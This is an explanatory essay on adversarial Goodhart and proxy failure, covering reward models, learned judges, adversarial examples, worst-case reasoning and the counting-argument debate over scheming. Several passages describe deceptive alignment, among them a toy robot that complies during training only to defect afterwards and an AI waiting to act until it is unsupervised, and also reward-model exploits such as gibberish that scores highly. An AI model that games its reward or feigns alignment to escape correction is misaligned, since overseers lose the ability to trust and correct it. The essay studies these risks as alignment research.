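# Adversarial Goodhart as a claim about the worst case, not about most proxies

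## Proxies, targets and the four forms of Goodhart's law

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a measure fails because someone with other aims has learned to score well on it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), used an example from basketball in his 2017 taxonomy of Goodhart failures. Height correlates with basketball ability, so a scout who cannot watch every college player does reasonably well by choosing from a list of heights. Once players learn that scouts rely on the list, those who want a professional contract have a reason to overstate their height, and the list becomes less informative when they do.

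The *target*, V, is a function that scores every input by what the scout wants, here basketball ability. Inputs can be players, but also a chatbot's answers, plans, or policies (rules for how to act). The *proxy*, U, is the measure the scout uses in place of the target. The *gap* at an input is U minus V, so a positive gap means the input's proxy score is too high. An *exploit* is an input with a high proxy score and a low target score, such as a clumsy player who is six foot five but listed at seven foot. A positive gap alone does not make an input an exploit, because a superb player who adds an inch to their listed height is overrated but still worth signing.

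Subtracting V from U makes sense only if the two share a scale, so the scout would first have to convert inches into the ability they predict. Where no common scale exists, rankings can do some of the work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a proxy as misspecified when it fails to preserve the target's ranking of outputs. (The survey also defines a "proxy gap", but as target minus proxy, so an overrated output has a negative gap in its notation.)

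The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits that generalization to Strathern, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to Hoskin in 1996. The slogan can be confusing because its "target" is the number people aim at, which is the proxy U, not V.

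Neither wording explains how the regularity collapses. Garrabrant's answer was that at least four different mechanisms go under the one name.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the *regressional* form, the proxy U is the target V plus noise X (U = V + X), so selecting for high U selects for both high V and high X. Height, for example, is an imperfect proxy for basketball ability. A random seven-footer in his twenties would probably play well, but not at a professional level, and the league's most valuable player when Garrabrant wrote was only six foot three. Gao and colleagues show that if V and X are independent and normally distributed, selection divides between target and noise in proportion to their variances. If both have mean zero and equal variance, a player who scores 4 on the proxy has an expected ability of 2. His score overstates his expected ability, but a higher score still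 means higher expected ability.

Garrabrant therefore called this by far the most benign of the four forms. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes later results that make this judgment conditional on how often very large errors occur. When they are rarer than very large values of the target, selection keeps helping. As they become relatively more common, harder selection becomes useless and then harmful.

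In the *extremal* form, selecting for high U leads to inputs unlike those on which anyone observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m), needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Garrabrant's mathematical example takes two correlated normal variables, U and V, and discards every point outside a large circle around the centre. Suppose we sample from the remaining points and keep the one with the highest U. V rises along with U while the sample is modest, but with an enormous sample the chosen point lies near the circle's rightmost edge, where U is at its maximum and V is only average.

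In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish two ways this can happen. The learned relationship may have been a simplification that held only approximately and over a limited range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can register and the gauge starts to read low.

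In the *causal* form, U and V correlate without U causing V, so an intervention that raises U can leave V unchanged. A coach who gives the team thick-soled shoes makes the players taller but doesn't improve their play. Garrabrant's test for this form is whether the failure disappears when the coach selects players who are already tall instead of adding height himself.

### The adversarial form

In Garrabrant's model, the *adversarial* form adds a second agent, A, with its own goal, W. W and V depend on common resources, so more of one tends to mean less of the other. If A knows that somebody is optimizing U as a proxy for V, A has an incentive to make the inputs with high U also the inputs with high W. To the degree that A succeeds, high U stops coinciding with high V. For the basketball hopeful, W is a contract, the common resource is the limited number of places on the team, and the manipulation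 is adding two inches to their height on a form.

The correlation between U and V may have been excellent for years, and A's incentive appears only when someone begins to act on U. A does not have to spoil the correlation everywhere. Garrabrant noted that an agent can manipulate a few cases with extreme proxy values more easily than all cases, so the adversarial form can work through the extremal one. In his main AI example, V is a system permanently doing what people want, U is the system doing so in training, while it lacks the power to take over, and W is whatever it would do with that power.

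Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 paper loosened the definition of adversarial Goodhart. They define a Goodhart effect as any case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they call the party who picks the proxy the regulator. In the causal form, an action of the regulator causes the collapse. In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals causes it. The agent's goals need only differ from the regulator's, not oppose them, and the definition no longer includes competition for resources. In their example of a teacher who alters test scores, the classification depends on the teacher's role. The failure is causal if she is the regulator, but they treat it as another case if she is an agent regulated by somebody else.

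They also split the adversarial form in two. In one, *adversarial misalignment*, the agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and makes its own selection first. Their model sets the regulator's proxy to the regulator's goal plus an error X, and the agent's metric to the agent's goal multiplied by X. In a toy version, X and the agent's goal are each +1 or −1, independently and with even odds. The agent keeps only the cases where their product is +1, so the two are either both +1 or both −1, and on average the agent hasn't gained anything yet. The regulator then selects for a high proxy score. This favours cases where X is +1, and so advances the agent's goal, which is also +1 in all of those that remain.

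They call the other half *cobra effects*, after a story (which they describe as "supposed") that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and so induced people to breed them. The agent need not be hostile to the regulator, who creates the agent's interest in the metric by attaching a reward to it. The agent then manipulates a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored.

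The adversarial category therefore includes a lying athlete, a snake breeder and an AI system waiting for an opportunity. An early critic of the taxonomy thought this too broad to be of much use. The critic also complained that statistical relationships define the regressional and extremal forms, and perhaps the causal one, while the presence of an agent defines the adversarial form. This difference makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap or that they cover every case.

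The complaint is fair, and the categories do overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant write that agents produce these failures "following any of the earlier paradigms". The player who lies about his height changes the measurement without changing his ability, which is the causal mechanism, but he is also an agent with his own goal. The other labels describe how a proxy broke, so they can apply alongside "adversarial", which describes who broke it. The critic later accepted the mismatch, reasoning that the phenomenon seems to defy any single formalism.

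Partly for this reason, "adversarial" has a narrow use and a broad one. Gao and colleagues use it narrowly, only for cases where the model under training actively manipulates the proxy, and in 2022 they judged their models too weak to do that. When they optimized language models against a learned proxy, quality rose and then fell, and they attributed most of the fall to the extremal form. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the word broadly. It interprets the taxonomy as separating benign drift from "optimization that seeks the gap", and treats the gap as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. On that reading, any search that homes in on a proxy's errors is adversarial, and the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured would probably qualify.

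An agent can do more to game an evaluation than score well on a fixed test. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation measures from one that works to make its outputs harder to evaluate. The paper names the second behaviour after the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that people corrupt the indicators by which others judge them. It presents its claims about this behaviour as conjectures.

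Both uses of "adversarial" bear on whether a proxy still tracks its target under search, but the two kinds of searcher need separate names. An *optimizer* is a process that selects inputs only for a high proxy score. A *hostile agent* has its own goal, which conflicts with the target, and uses the proxy to advance that goal. Both can find the same exploit, but the harm they do with it differs.

### Reward models, learned judges and adversarial examples

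Much of the experimental evidence on proxies under search comes from machine learning, where the proxy is often itself a trained model.

A *reward model* is a model trained on preference judgments to score responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how it is used to train a chatbot. Developers first train a language model to follow questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling answers, scoring them with the reward model, and adjusting the language model towards higher scores. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean 50%, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Only differences matter, so adding ten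 points to every score would change no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". If longer answers were always better in the training data, as in an example from Gao and colleagues, the reward model may also wrongly score answers higher the longer they get, without limit.

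A *learned judge* is a language model used to grade or compare outputs, usually against written criteria. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) lists the common arrangements, in which the judge picks the better of two answers or grades a single answer, with or without a reference answer. Judges are cheaper and faster than human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks. It also reports that the order of the answers can sway a comparison, that judges favour their own text, and that in one study two small judges gave highly repeatable grades that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. The 80% figure comes from ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show how a judge would grade an answer chosen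 because of the grade it gets.

An *adversarial example* is an input, found by search, on which a model makes a mistake even though it does well on ordinary inputs. The standard illustration is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels after changes too slight for a person to notice. Gao and colleagues cite work going back to 2013 that found such inputs for all kinds of neural networks. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can also be fooled, scoring gibberish above meaningful reference answers. They use "adversarial" in the broad sense, since they searched only for high scores. The gibberish is an exploit because the proxy rates it highly and nobody wants it, whereas an adversarial example that makes a reward model underrate a good answer is not an exploit.

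## Three claims about proxy failure and the argument built on them

Some reward models score gibberish above a good answer, which proves that they have exploits. People draw at least three conclusions from cases like these: that most proxies fail under optimization, that every imperfect proxy has an exploit, or that the particular proxy someone relies on has an exploit a searcher could find. Evidence for one of these conclusions often doesn't support the others.

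To state the claims exactly, whoever makes them must first fix a threshold h for "high" and a lower threshold l for "low". An input x is an exploit of the proxy U, written E(U, x), if U(x) is at least h and V(x) is at most l. Let C be a class of proxies, w a weighting over that class, U₀ the proxy in use, and R the set of inputs a given searcher can reach within its budget.

- The *majority claim*: w({U in C : U fails when optimized}) > 1/2. More than half of the proxies in the class, by weight, fail when an optimizer with a stated budget selects inputs by their score.
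- The *universal claim*: for every U in C that is not equivalent to V, there is an x such that E(U, x). Equivalent here means that U ranks all inputs in the same order as V.
- The *worst-case claim*: there is an x in R such that E(U₀, x).

The majority claim has no definite meaning until someone states how to weight the proxies. Suppose the basketball scout has three candidate proxies: height in inches, height in centimetres, and points scored per game. Players can lie about their height but not about their points, so two of the three proxies fail. If the scout counts height as one proxy, only one of the two fails, which is not a majority, even though the players are the same.

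The universal claim allows no exceptions, so it needs no weighting, but whether it is true depends on the class of proxies. Suppose the class contains only proxies that never differ from V by more than e, where e is less than h − l. If such a proxy scores an input at h or more, V scores it at h − e or more, which is above l. No proxy in this class has an exploit, although many of them rank some inputs in the wrong order. The universal claim is therefore false for this class, though it may be true for a different one.

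One reachable exploit of one proxy is enough to make the worst-case claim true. The claim requires a searcher, because R depends on who is searching and with what budget. It can be true of a reward model when a laboratory attacks it with thousands of processors, but false of the same model when a user types in a few odd messages.

### Two shares and 1,000 proxies

The share of proxies in a class that have exploits is easy to confuse with the share of inputs on which a single proxy is badly wrong. Accuracy figures, such as how often learned judges agree with people, are measured over inputs, so we can't infer from them how many of those judges have an exploit.

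Suppose an organisation has 1,000 candidate proxies, weights them equally, and will use one. None ranks inputs exactly as the target does. Call a proxy flawed if it has at least one exploit and sound if it has none. Assume for now that searchers can reach any exploit.

If ten of the 1,000 proxies are flawed, a manager who picks at random gets a flawed one 1% of the time. But suppose the people being assessed choose the proxy, as if a builder could choose which of 1,000 inspectors will look at his house. If he wants to hide bad wiring and knows which ten inspectors would miss it, he will pick one of them every time. The chance of failure rises from 1% to 100%, even though the share of flawed proxies is still 1%.

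Now suppose that all 1,000 proxies are flawed, each on only one input in a billion. The universal claim holds for this class. Yet testing one of the proxies on a million random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding an exploit, so each proxy would pass almost any ordinary test. Whether a proxy fails in use depends on the search method. Someone limited to a thousand random guesses has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the exploit, but someone who can go straight to it will succeed against every proxy.

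Finally, suppose that 900 of the proxies are flawed but the organisation deploys one of the 100 sound ones. The majority claim is still true, but the deployed proxy does not fail.

| Case | Majority claim | Universal claim | Worst-case claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed, an adversary picks the proxy | False | False | True |
| All flawed on one input in a billion, 1,000 random guesses | False (almost certainly) | True | False (almost certainly) |
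| 900 flawed, a sound one in use | True | False | False |

Exactly one claim is true in each row, so none of the three implies another without extra assumptions. The worst-case claim follows from the universal claim about a class if the proxy in use belongs to that class, the proxy is not equivalent to the target, and the searcher can reach every input. In practice, the last assumption is usually the doubtful one.

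### Who chooses last

The 1,000 proxies that each err on one input in a billion might all err on the same inputs or on different ones. "For every proxy there is an exploit" (∀U ∃x E(U, x)) allows the exploit to differ from proxy to proxy, while "one exploit fools every proxy" (∃x ∀U E(U, x)) requires the same input throughout. An input that fools every proxy is an exploit of each, so the second claim implies the first, but not vice versa.

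An example with two building inspectors shows why. One checks only the plumbing, the other checks only the wiring, and houses have no other faults. Each inspector will pass a house whose only fault is the one he doesn't check for. No bad house passes both inspections, because one of the inspectors checks for whatever fault it has.

The order of the quantifiers matches the order of moves. A builder who learns which inspector is coming before he decides where to cut corners needs only the weaker claim to hold, since he can choose a fault that inspector will miss. If he has to build first and the owner then picks an inspector at random, he gets away with one fault half the time. With 1,000 proxies that have no exploits in common, a searcher who had to commit to one exploit before a proxy was picked at random would succeed one time in 1,000. Chatbot training usually puts the searcher in the better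 position, because the reward model is built first.

If researchers break every reward model they try, using a different input for each, they have supported only the weaker claim. To support the stronger one, they would have to find a single input that breaks all of them.

### Being optimized against

The difference between a random draw and a choice by someone with an interest in the result is central to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021). Shlegeris listed the reasons for assuming that something will go as badly as it could, and argued that alignment researchers often conflate two of them.

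One reason is that you are "being optimized against". Suppose a team of ten smart people checks an AI system's proposed actions for hidden traps, and the system has goals that conflict with theirs. Shlegeris expects the system to find something harmful that the team misses. A different reason is that the space you are selecting from happens to contain mostly bad things, which can be true even if nobody is working against you.

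(Some worst-case assumptions predict nothing at all. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. The assumption helps them choose a problem, and they can make it without believing that eavesdroppers are common.)

Both situations can arise in training a neural network. Developers generally use *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters to improve its score on a sample of examples. The proxy is performance in training and the target is performance after release. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how a model could exploit the difference. A model that had its own goal and understood that it was in training might perform well only to keep SGD from changing that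 goal. The paper calls this hypothetical behaviour *deceptive alignment* and classes it as an instance of adversarial Goodhart.

Their toy example is a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible in five runs. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes to B in either of them, the developers correct it and it goes to A from then on. A robot that heads straight for B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs can go to B in the remaining three.

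Shlegeris pointed out that the robot and SGD search differently. A misaligned model, once it exists, looks for whatever serves its goal, so blocking only some of its ways through training achieves little. SGD doesn't search for misaligned models, so the risk depends on how common misaligned models that can pass through training undetected are among those it might find, not on whether any exist. He wrote that if half the policies SGD might find were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving. He admitted that he had been confusing the two cases until shortly before he wrote the essay.

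Partial fixes also have different effects in the two cases. If one in 100 of the models that training might produce is misaligned, a new method that removes nine tenths of the misaligned ones lowers the risk to about one in 1,000. But if a misaligned model already exists and has ten ways to deceive its overseers, it can still use one of them after they block the other nine.

If an AI system chose its actions at random, we would probably be safe as long as only a few of its possible actions were disastrous, but this inference fails if the system searches among them. Shlegeris rejects the inference for systems that optimize against us and refers to Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018), which explains how search can turn a tiny probability into a near certainty.

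The opposite mistake is to treat a draw as a search. Someone claims that training will probably produce a deceptive model, hears that such models may be rare, and replies that a clever enough adversary will get through anyway. This reply assumes that the deceptive model already exists, which is the point in dispute. If nobody ever instantiates the model, it "never gets a chance to pervert your optimization process", as Shlegeris put it. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a deceptive model might interfere with its own updates, for instance by making itself brittle so that any change to its goal would damage its performance. That could make such a model harder to remove, but it does not make SGD more likely to produce one.

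Garrabrant, however, meant his point to cover any optimization, adversarial or not. SGD is an optimizer, and it amplifies whatever raises the training score. A slightly higher training score than honest models could lead SGD to deceptive models even if they were rare, and a slightly lower one could lead it away from them even if they were common. "How common" therefore has to mean how often training would arrive at such models, which may be very different from how many of them are possible.

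### The dispute over counting

A *counting argument* is an inference from the premise that there are more bad models than good ones to the conclusion that training will probably yield a bad one. A model's learned goal is a proxy for the goal its developers intended, so the argument relies on a majority claim about the goals that do well in training.

Hubinger and colleagues argued in this way that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment, in which the model's goal still matches the intended one outside training. Many goals produce the same behaviour on the training data, and most of them diverge from the intended goal elsewhere. Once a model understands what training rewards, it can perform well whatever its goal is, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. They also listed considerations on the other side, such as the computation a deceptive model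 must use to look for chances to defect, and they called the analysis speculative. Hubinger later argued in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) that deception is the default outcome.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined two versions of the argument. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In the strict version, far more scheming goals than non-scheming goals earn high reward, so, other things equal, SGD should select a schemer. Carlsmith gave this version less weight because SGD might favour one class of model over another. Similarly, Bob may have eaten Mexican food because he prefers it, even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantive weight unless someone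 can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming the model has goals and understands its situation.

He also showed that a lopsided count of goals may matter little. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming one. A hundred training updates would bring that ratio down to one to one if each halved the number of scheming goals remaining, and a hundred updates can take little compute. The strength of the selection against schemers therefore matters at least as much as the count.

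Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked both versions with a parody. Far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize, so by the same reasoning neural networks should almost always fail on new data. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions get all 992 sums right. Networks learn to add even though the share of these functions that also get more than half of the test problems right was too small for standard high-precision software to calculate.

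They also described an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for bad networks by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded a classifier for doing poorly on held-out data. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on test data, even though the bad networks usually lay close to the ones it finds. If training accuracy is the proxy and accuracy on new data is the target, the bad networks are exploits, and the search found them only when it rewarded failure on new data. This is strong, direct evidence that Shlegeris was right to separate the two cases, at least for small classifiers that have no goals of their own.

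Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability in the absence of a reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If you pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, it is 1/2. If you pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, it is 1/4. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning here until one specifies a sampling process,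 and the same is true of "most goals".

Belrose and Pope conclude from all this that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody removes a reason to expect scheming but gives no reason to rule it out, so their low figure also depends on claims about what SGD favours, such as a bias towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. They gave these claims only briefly.

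Commenters on the essay objected that the parody counts the wrong things. SGD adjusts parameters, and a simple function corresponds to many more parameter settings than a complicated one, because the parameters it does not use can take almost any value. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalize. One defender added that under every reasonable weighting he had tried, most goals that do well in training are still not the ones we want. A critic replied that the argument then depended on the weighting rather than the counting. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about a coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

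The critic also cited a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the model learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although an enormous number of strange goals would have fitted the new data equally well. Another participant answered that this model was far from capable of scheming, and that a model capable of it would behave correctly in training whatever its goal was, so moving the coin would not expose it.

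Much the same argument took place in the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety* in May 2026. One commenter argued that friendly goals are rare under almost any weighting unless someone builds very specific information into it. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an analogy from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, yet it turned out not to be hard to create a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers train real systems.

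A count seems a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about how training selects among models, but even modest knowledge of the selection can override it. The disagreement is unlikely to end soon. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), informal arguments from misalignment have not convinced their opponents, which is why a growing number of theorists have turned to formal theorems about power-seeking.

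### The worst-case argument in five premises

Someone who expects a particular proxy to fail does not have to win the dispute over counting. They can argue from five premises about the proxy in use:

1. The proxy has an exploit.
2. The exploit is reachable for some searcher.
3. That searcher's search favours the exploit.
4. The loss from its use is large.
5. The searcher uses it before anyone corrects the proxy.

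Shlegeris in effect gave the first three premises when he suggested how to answer someone who finds a failure far-fetched. If an adversary is selecting the actions, he would agree that the bad action is weird, then ask the objector to show that there is no adversarial selection, that bad actions don't exist, or that they are too hard for the adversary to find. These three premises are enough to conclude that the proxy will fail. To conclude that the failure will do serious harm, one also has to know how much damage it can do and whether anyone can step in first.

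The argument depends on all five premises, so a critic has to refute only one. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true only about a third of the time. But making exploits rarer does not refute any premise unless it also puts the remaining exploits out of reach or keeps the search away from them.

A critic who denies that an exploit exists is claiming that the proxy is sound on every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Ordinary testing cannot establish this, so the critic needs a proof, for example that the gap never exceeds some small bound.

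A critic who denies reachability can accept that exploits exist but argue that they take too long to find. Passwords protect accounts in this way. Some string will open the account, but a thief who has to guess runs out of time. This argument depends on assumptions about the searcher, because rarity helps only against blind guessing. The number of wrong passwords doesn't slow down a thief who has watched the owner type the right one.

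The search may not favour the exploit because nobody is optimizing the proxy, as when a scout keeps his list of heights secret and the players have no reason to lie. It may also not favour the exploit because a good answer scores higher. An optimizer that takes the highest-scoring answer will choose a good answer that scores 9 over an exploit that scores 8, although a hostile agent may still use the exploit if 8 is enough to pass. Counting arguments don't settle whether the search favours the exploit, because even if most inputs were exploits, a search for high scores might still select one of the remaining good inputs.

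The size of the loss depends on what people use the proxy for. Gibberish in a chat window wastes a few seconds of the reader's time. The same error in a reward model does more harm if training reinforces it over millions of answers, and more still if the resulting system controls something important. A proxy with many reachable exploits can still be worth using where each failure does little harm.

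The last way to deny the argument is to say that people will notice the problem and repair the proxy in time. This is often plausible when the searcher is an optimizer, which has no reason to hide what it finds. If a chatbot starts producing gibberish, its developers will see it and can retrain the reward model. It is much less plausible when the searcher is a hostile agent that understands how correction works. The robot on the grid goes to corner A as long as anyone is correcting it, and Shlegeris expects a misaligned AI system to wait in the same way until its developers have connected it to the internet.

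## How search turns a rare error into the selected outcome

Suppose a share p of all inputs are exploits, and a searcher draws inputs at random. A single draw misses the exploits with probability 1 − p. N independent draws all miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one hits an exploit is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

While N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of finding an exploit is close to pN, so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles it. The chance reaches about 63% when N equals 1/p and 95% when N is three times as large. If one input in a million is an exploit, a thousand draws will find one 0.1% of the time, and three million will find one 95% of the time.

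### Choosing the best of N

Finding an exploit matters only if the searcher then selects it. Suppose the target V follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy U equals V on all but one in a million inputs. On those inputs, U is 10 and V is −5. The searcher draws N inputs and keeps the one with the highest U.

Ordinary inputs almost never score above 10 (about 8 in 10²⁴ do), so the search selects an exploit whenever the batch contains one. The expected quality of the selected input is −5 times the chance that the batch contains an exploit, plus the average quality of the best of N ordinary inputs times the chance that it doesn't.

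| Draws (N) | Chance of an exploit in the batch | Average best ordinary input | Expected V of the selected input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9 | −1.4 |
| 5,000,000 | 99.3% | 5.2 | −4.9 |

Expected quality rises with more search at first, peaks at a little over 3.8 with about 25,000 draws, and then falls until the searcher is almost certain to get the worst available result. Yet this proxy has a correlation of about 0.9999 with its target, and someone who checked 25,000 random inputs would have a 97.5% chance of finding nothing wrong with it.

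If the error is reversed, so that the exceptional input has U = −10 and V = 5, the searcher passes over it every time because the ordinary inputs in the batch score higher. With a million draws, the selected input has an expected quality of about 4.9, and with five million, about 5.2. The error still causes some loss, since the searcher sometimes takes a 4.8 when a 5 was available, and the loss would be much greater if the underrated input had V = 50. But the searcher is no worse off than if that input had never existed. The two errors are equally rare and equally large, at 15 points each, but a search for high U selects only the overrated input.

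Search also favors overestimates when the errors average out to zero. In an auction where everyone bids an item's true value of $10 plus some random error, the winner probably bid too much. This is the *winner's curse*. The *optimizer's curse* extends it to any choice of the option with the highest estimated value. The Arbital entry *Goodhart's Curse* illustrates it with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100 in our estimates. If we take the action with the highest estimate, we will pick one of the bad five about 90% of the time, because their estimates vary so much more.

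Someone who knows how good actions usually are, and how noisy each estimate is, can correct for this by discounting extreme estimates. But the discount is also an estimate, and a wide enough search will find actions for which it is too small.

*Goodhart's curse* is AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful agent that optimizes U in place of V will tend to seek out inputs where U is much higher than V. This requires no ill will, because inputs with a very high U are unusually likely to be overrated. According to Arbital, nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly. It gives correlated normal variables, as in the regressional form, as a case where choosing the highest U still works.

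### Rare inputs and unlikely exploits

Garrabrant made the general case in *Optimization Amplifies*, using a long list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The chance that a randomly chosen number exceeds 4 is about 0.003% (he gave about 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4). But the largest number on the list almost certainly exceeds 4. With a million numbers, the chance that none of them does is about 2 in 100 trillion.

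Strong search can also magnify a tiny difference between two objectives. Suppose we draw numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and want the one furthest from 0.499. Among ten numbers, the winner may lie near either end, and choosing the one furthest from 0.501 would give much the same result. Among a million, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly very close to 1, while the one furthest from 0.501 is almost certainly very close to 0. Garrabrant concluded that strong optimization requires telling 99.99% from 100%.

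Garrabrant had opened the post by asking whether any number above 1 can be written with only 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 6. The number 82,000 meets this condition for bases 2 to 5. Nobody has proved that no number meets it for base 6 too, but a rough calculation makes one very unlikely. There are about 2^k numbers with k digits in base 6 that consist only of 0s and 1s. Each has about 1.1k digits in base 5, and we would expect each of those digits to be 0 or 1 two times in five. The expected number of successes therefore shrinks by more than a quarter with every extra digit, even without considering bases 3 and 4. A check of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found none. If he had to choose, Garrabrant would rather let the world's survival depend on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying it.

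He thought this relaxed attitude would be a mistake in AI alignment, because optimization amplifies small probabilities. A reader replied that the puzzle supports the opposite conclusion, because the number either exists or it doesn't, and creating a superintelligence won't change that.

If none of a proxy's inputs are exploits, p is zero, and so is 1 − (1 − p)^N for every N. If 0.01% of the inputs are exploits, a large enough search is nearly certain to find one, but searching more doesn't change a 0.01% chance that the proxy has any exploits at all. Garrabrant's argument therefore applies to proxies that already have an exploit and gives no reason to think that a particular proxy has one.

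### Directed search

The formula assumes the searcher picks at random. Imagine a lock with 20 switches that opens in only one of its 1,048,576 settings. Someone guessing at random will usually need hundreds of thousands of tries. But if a light on the lock gets brighter with every correct switch, they can flip the switches one at a time and keep each change that brightens the light. This opens the lock in about 20 tries, even though the share of settings that open it is the same.

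A trained model's gradient can guide the search, because it gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest. A searcher can then take many small steps uphill instead of starting afresh with each draw. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) also speeds up the search by making high-scoring outputs more likely in the next round, so the share p changes during training. If an exploit's probability doubles with each round, it rises from one in a million to about one half in 19 rounds. Training can move toward an exploit before it has appeared, if milder versions of it already score well. Training with a reward model that overrates length, for example, can first produce slightly long answers and later absurdly long ones.

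A small p therefore guarantees a long search only if the search is blind. How much a directed search helps depends on the scores around the exploit. In the best-of-N example, U equals V everywhere except at the exploit, so the scores don't rise toward it and a directed search may do no better than random draws.

### Errors close to almost every input

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, shows how large the difference between blind and directed search can be. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, half from each sphere.

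The researchers then started from ordinary points and used gradients to move each one towards a misclassification while keeping it on its own sphere. They found errors within 1,000 steps. If the proxy is the network's confidence that a point lies on the outer sphere, the misclassified points on the inner sphere are exploits. The average distance from a random inner point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

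They also proved a limit on how far the nearest error can be, on average, in this arrangement. Suppose that points are spread evenly over the inner sphere in n dimensions, and let p here be the share of them that the model classifies correctly, where p is at least 0.5 and below 1. The average straight-line distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is then at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The theorem assumes nothing about how the model works or was trained.

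The proof starts from a result in geometry. For a given total area of errors, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from everything else is a single round cap, like the one around the North Pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap that covers 1% of the surface is far from most places. In high dimensions, however, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts only about 0.10 above the equator, so it is close to nearly every point. Making errors 10,000 times rarer, so that the cap covers one millionth of the surface, only doubles that distance, to about 0.21.

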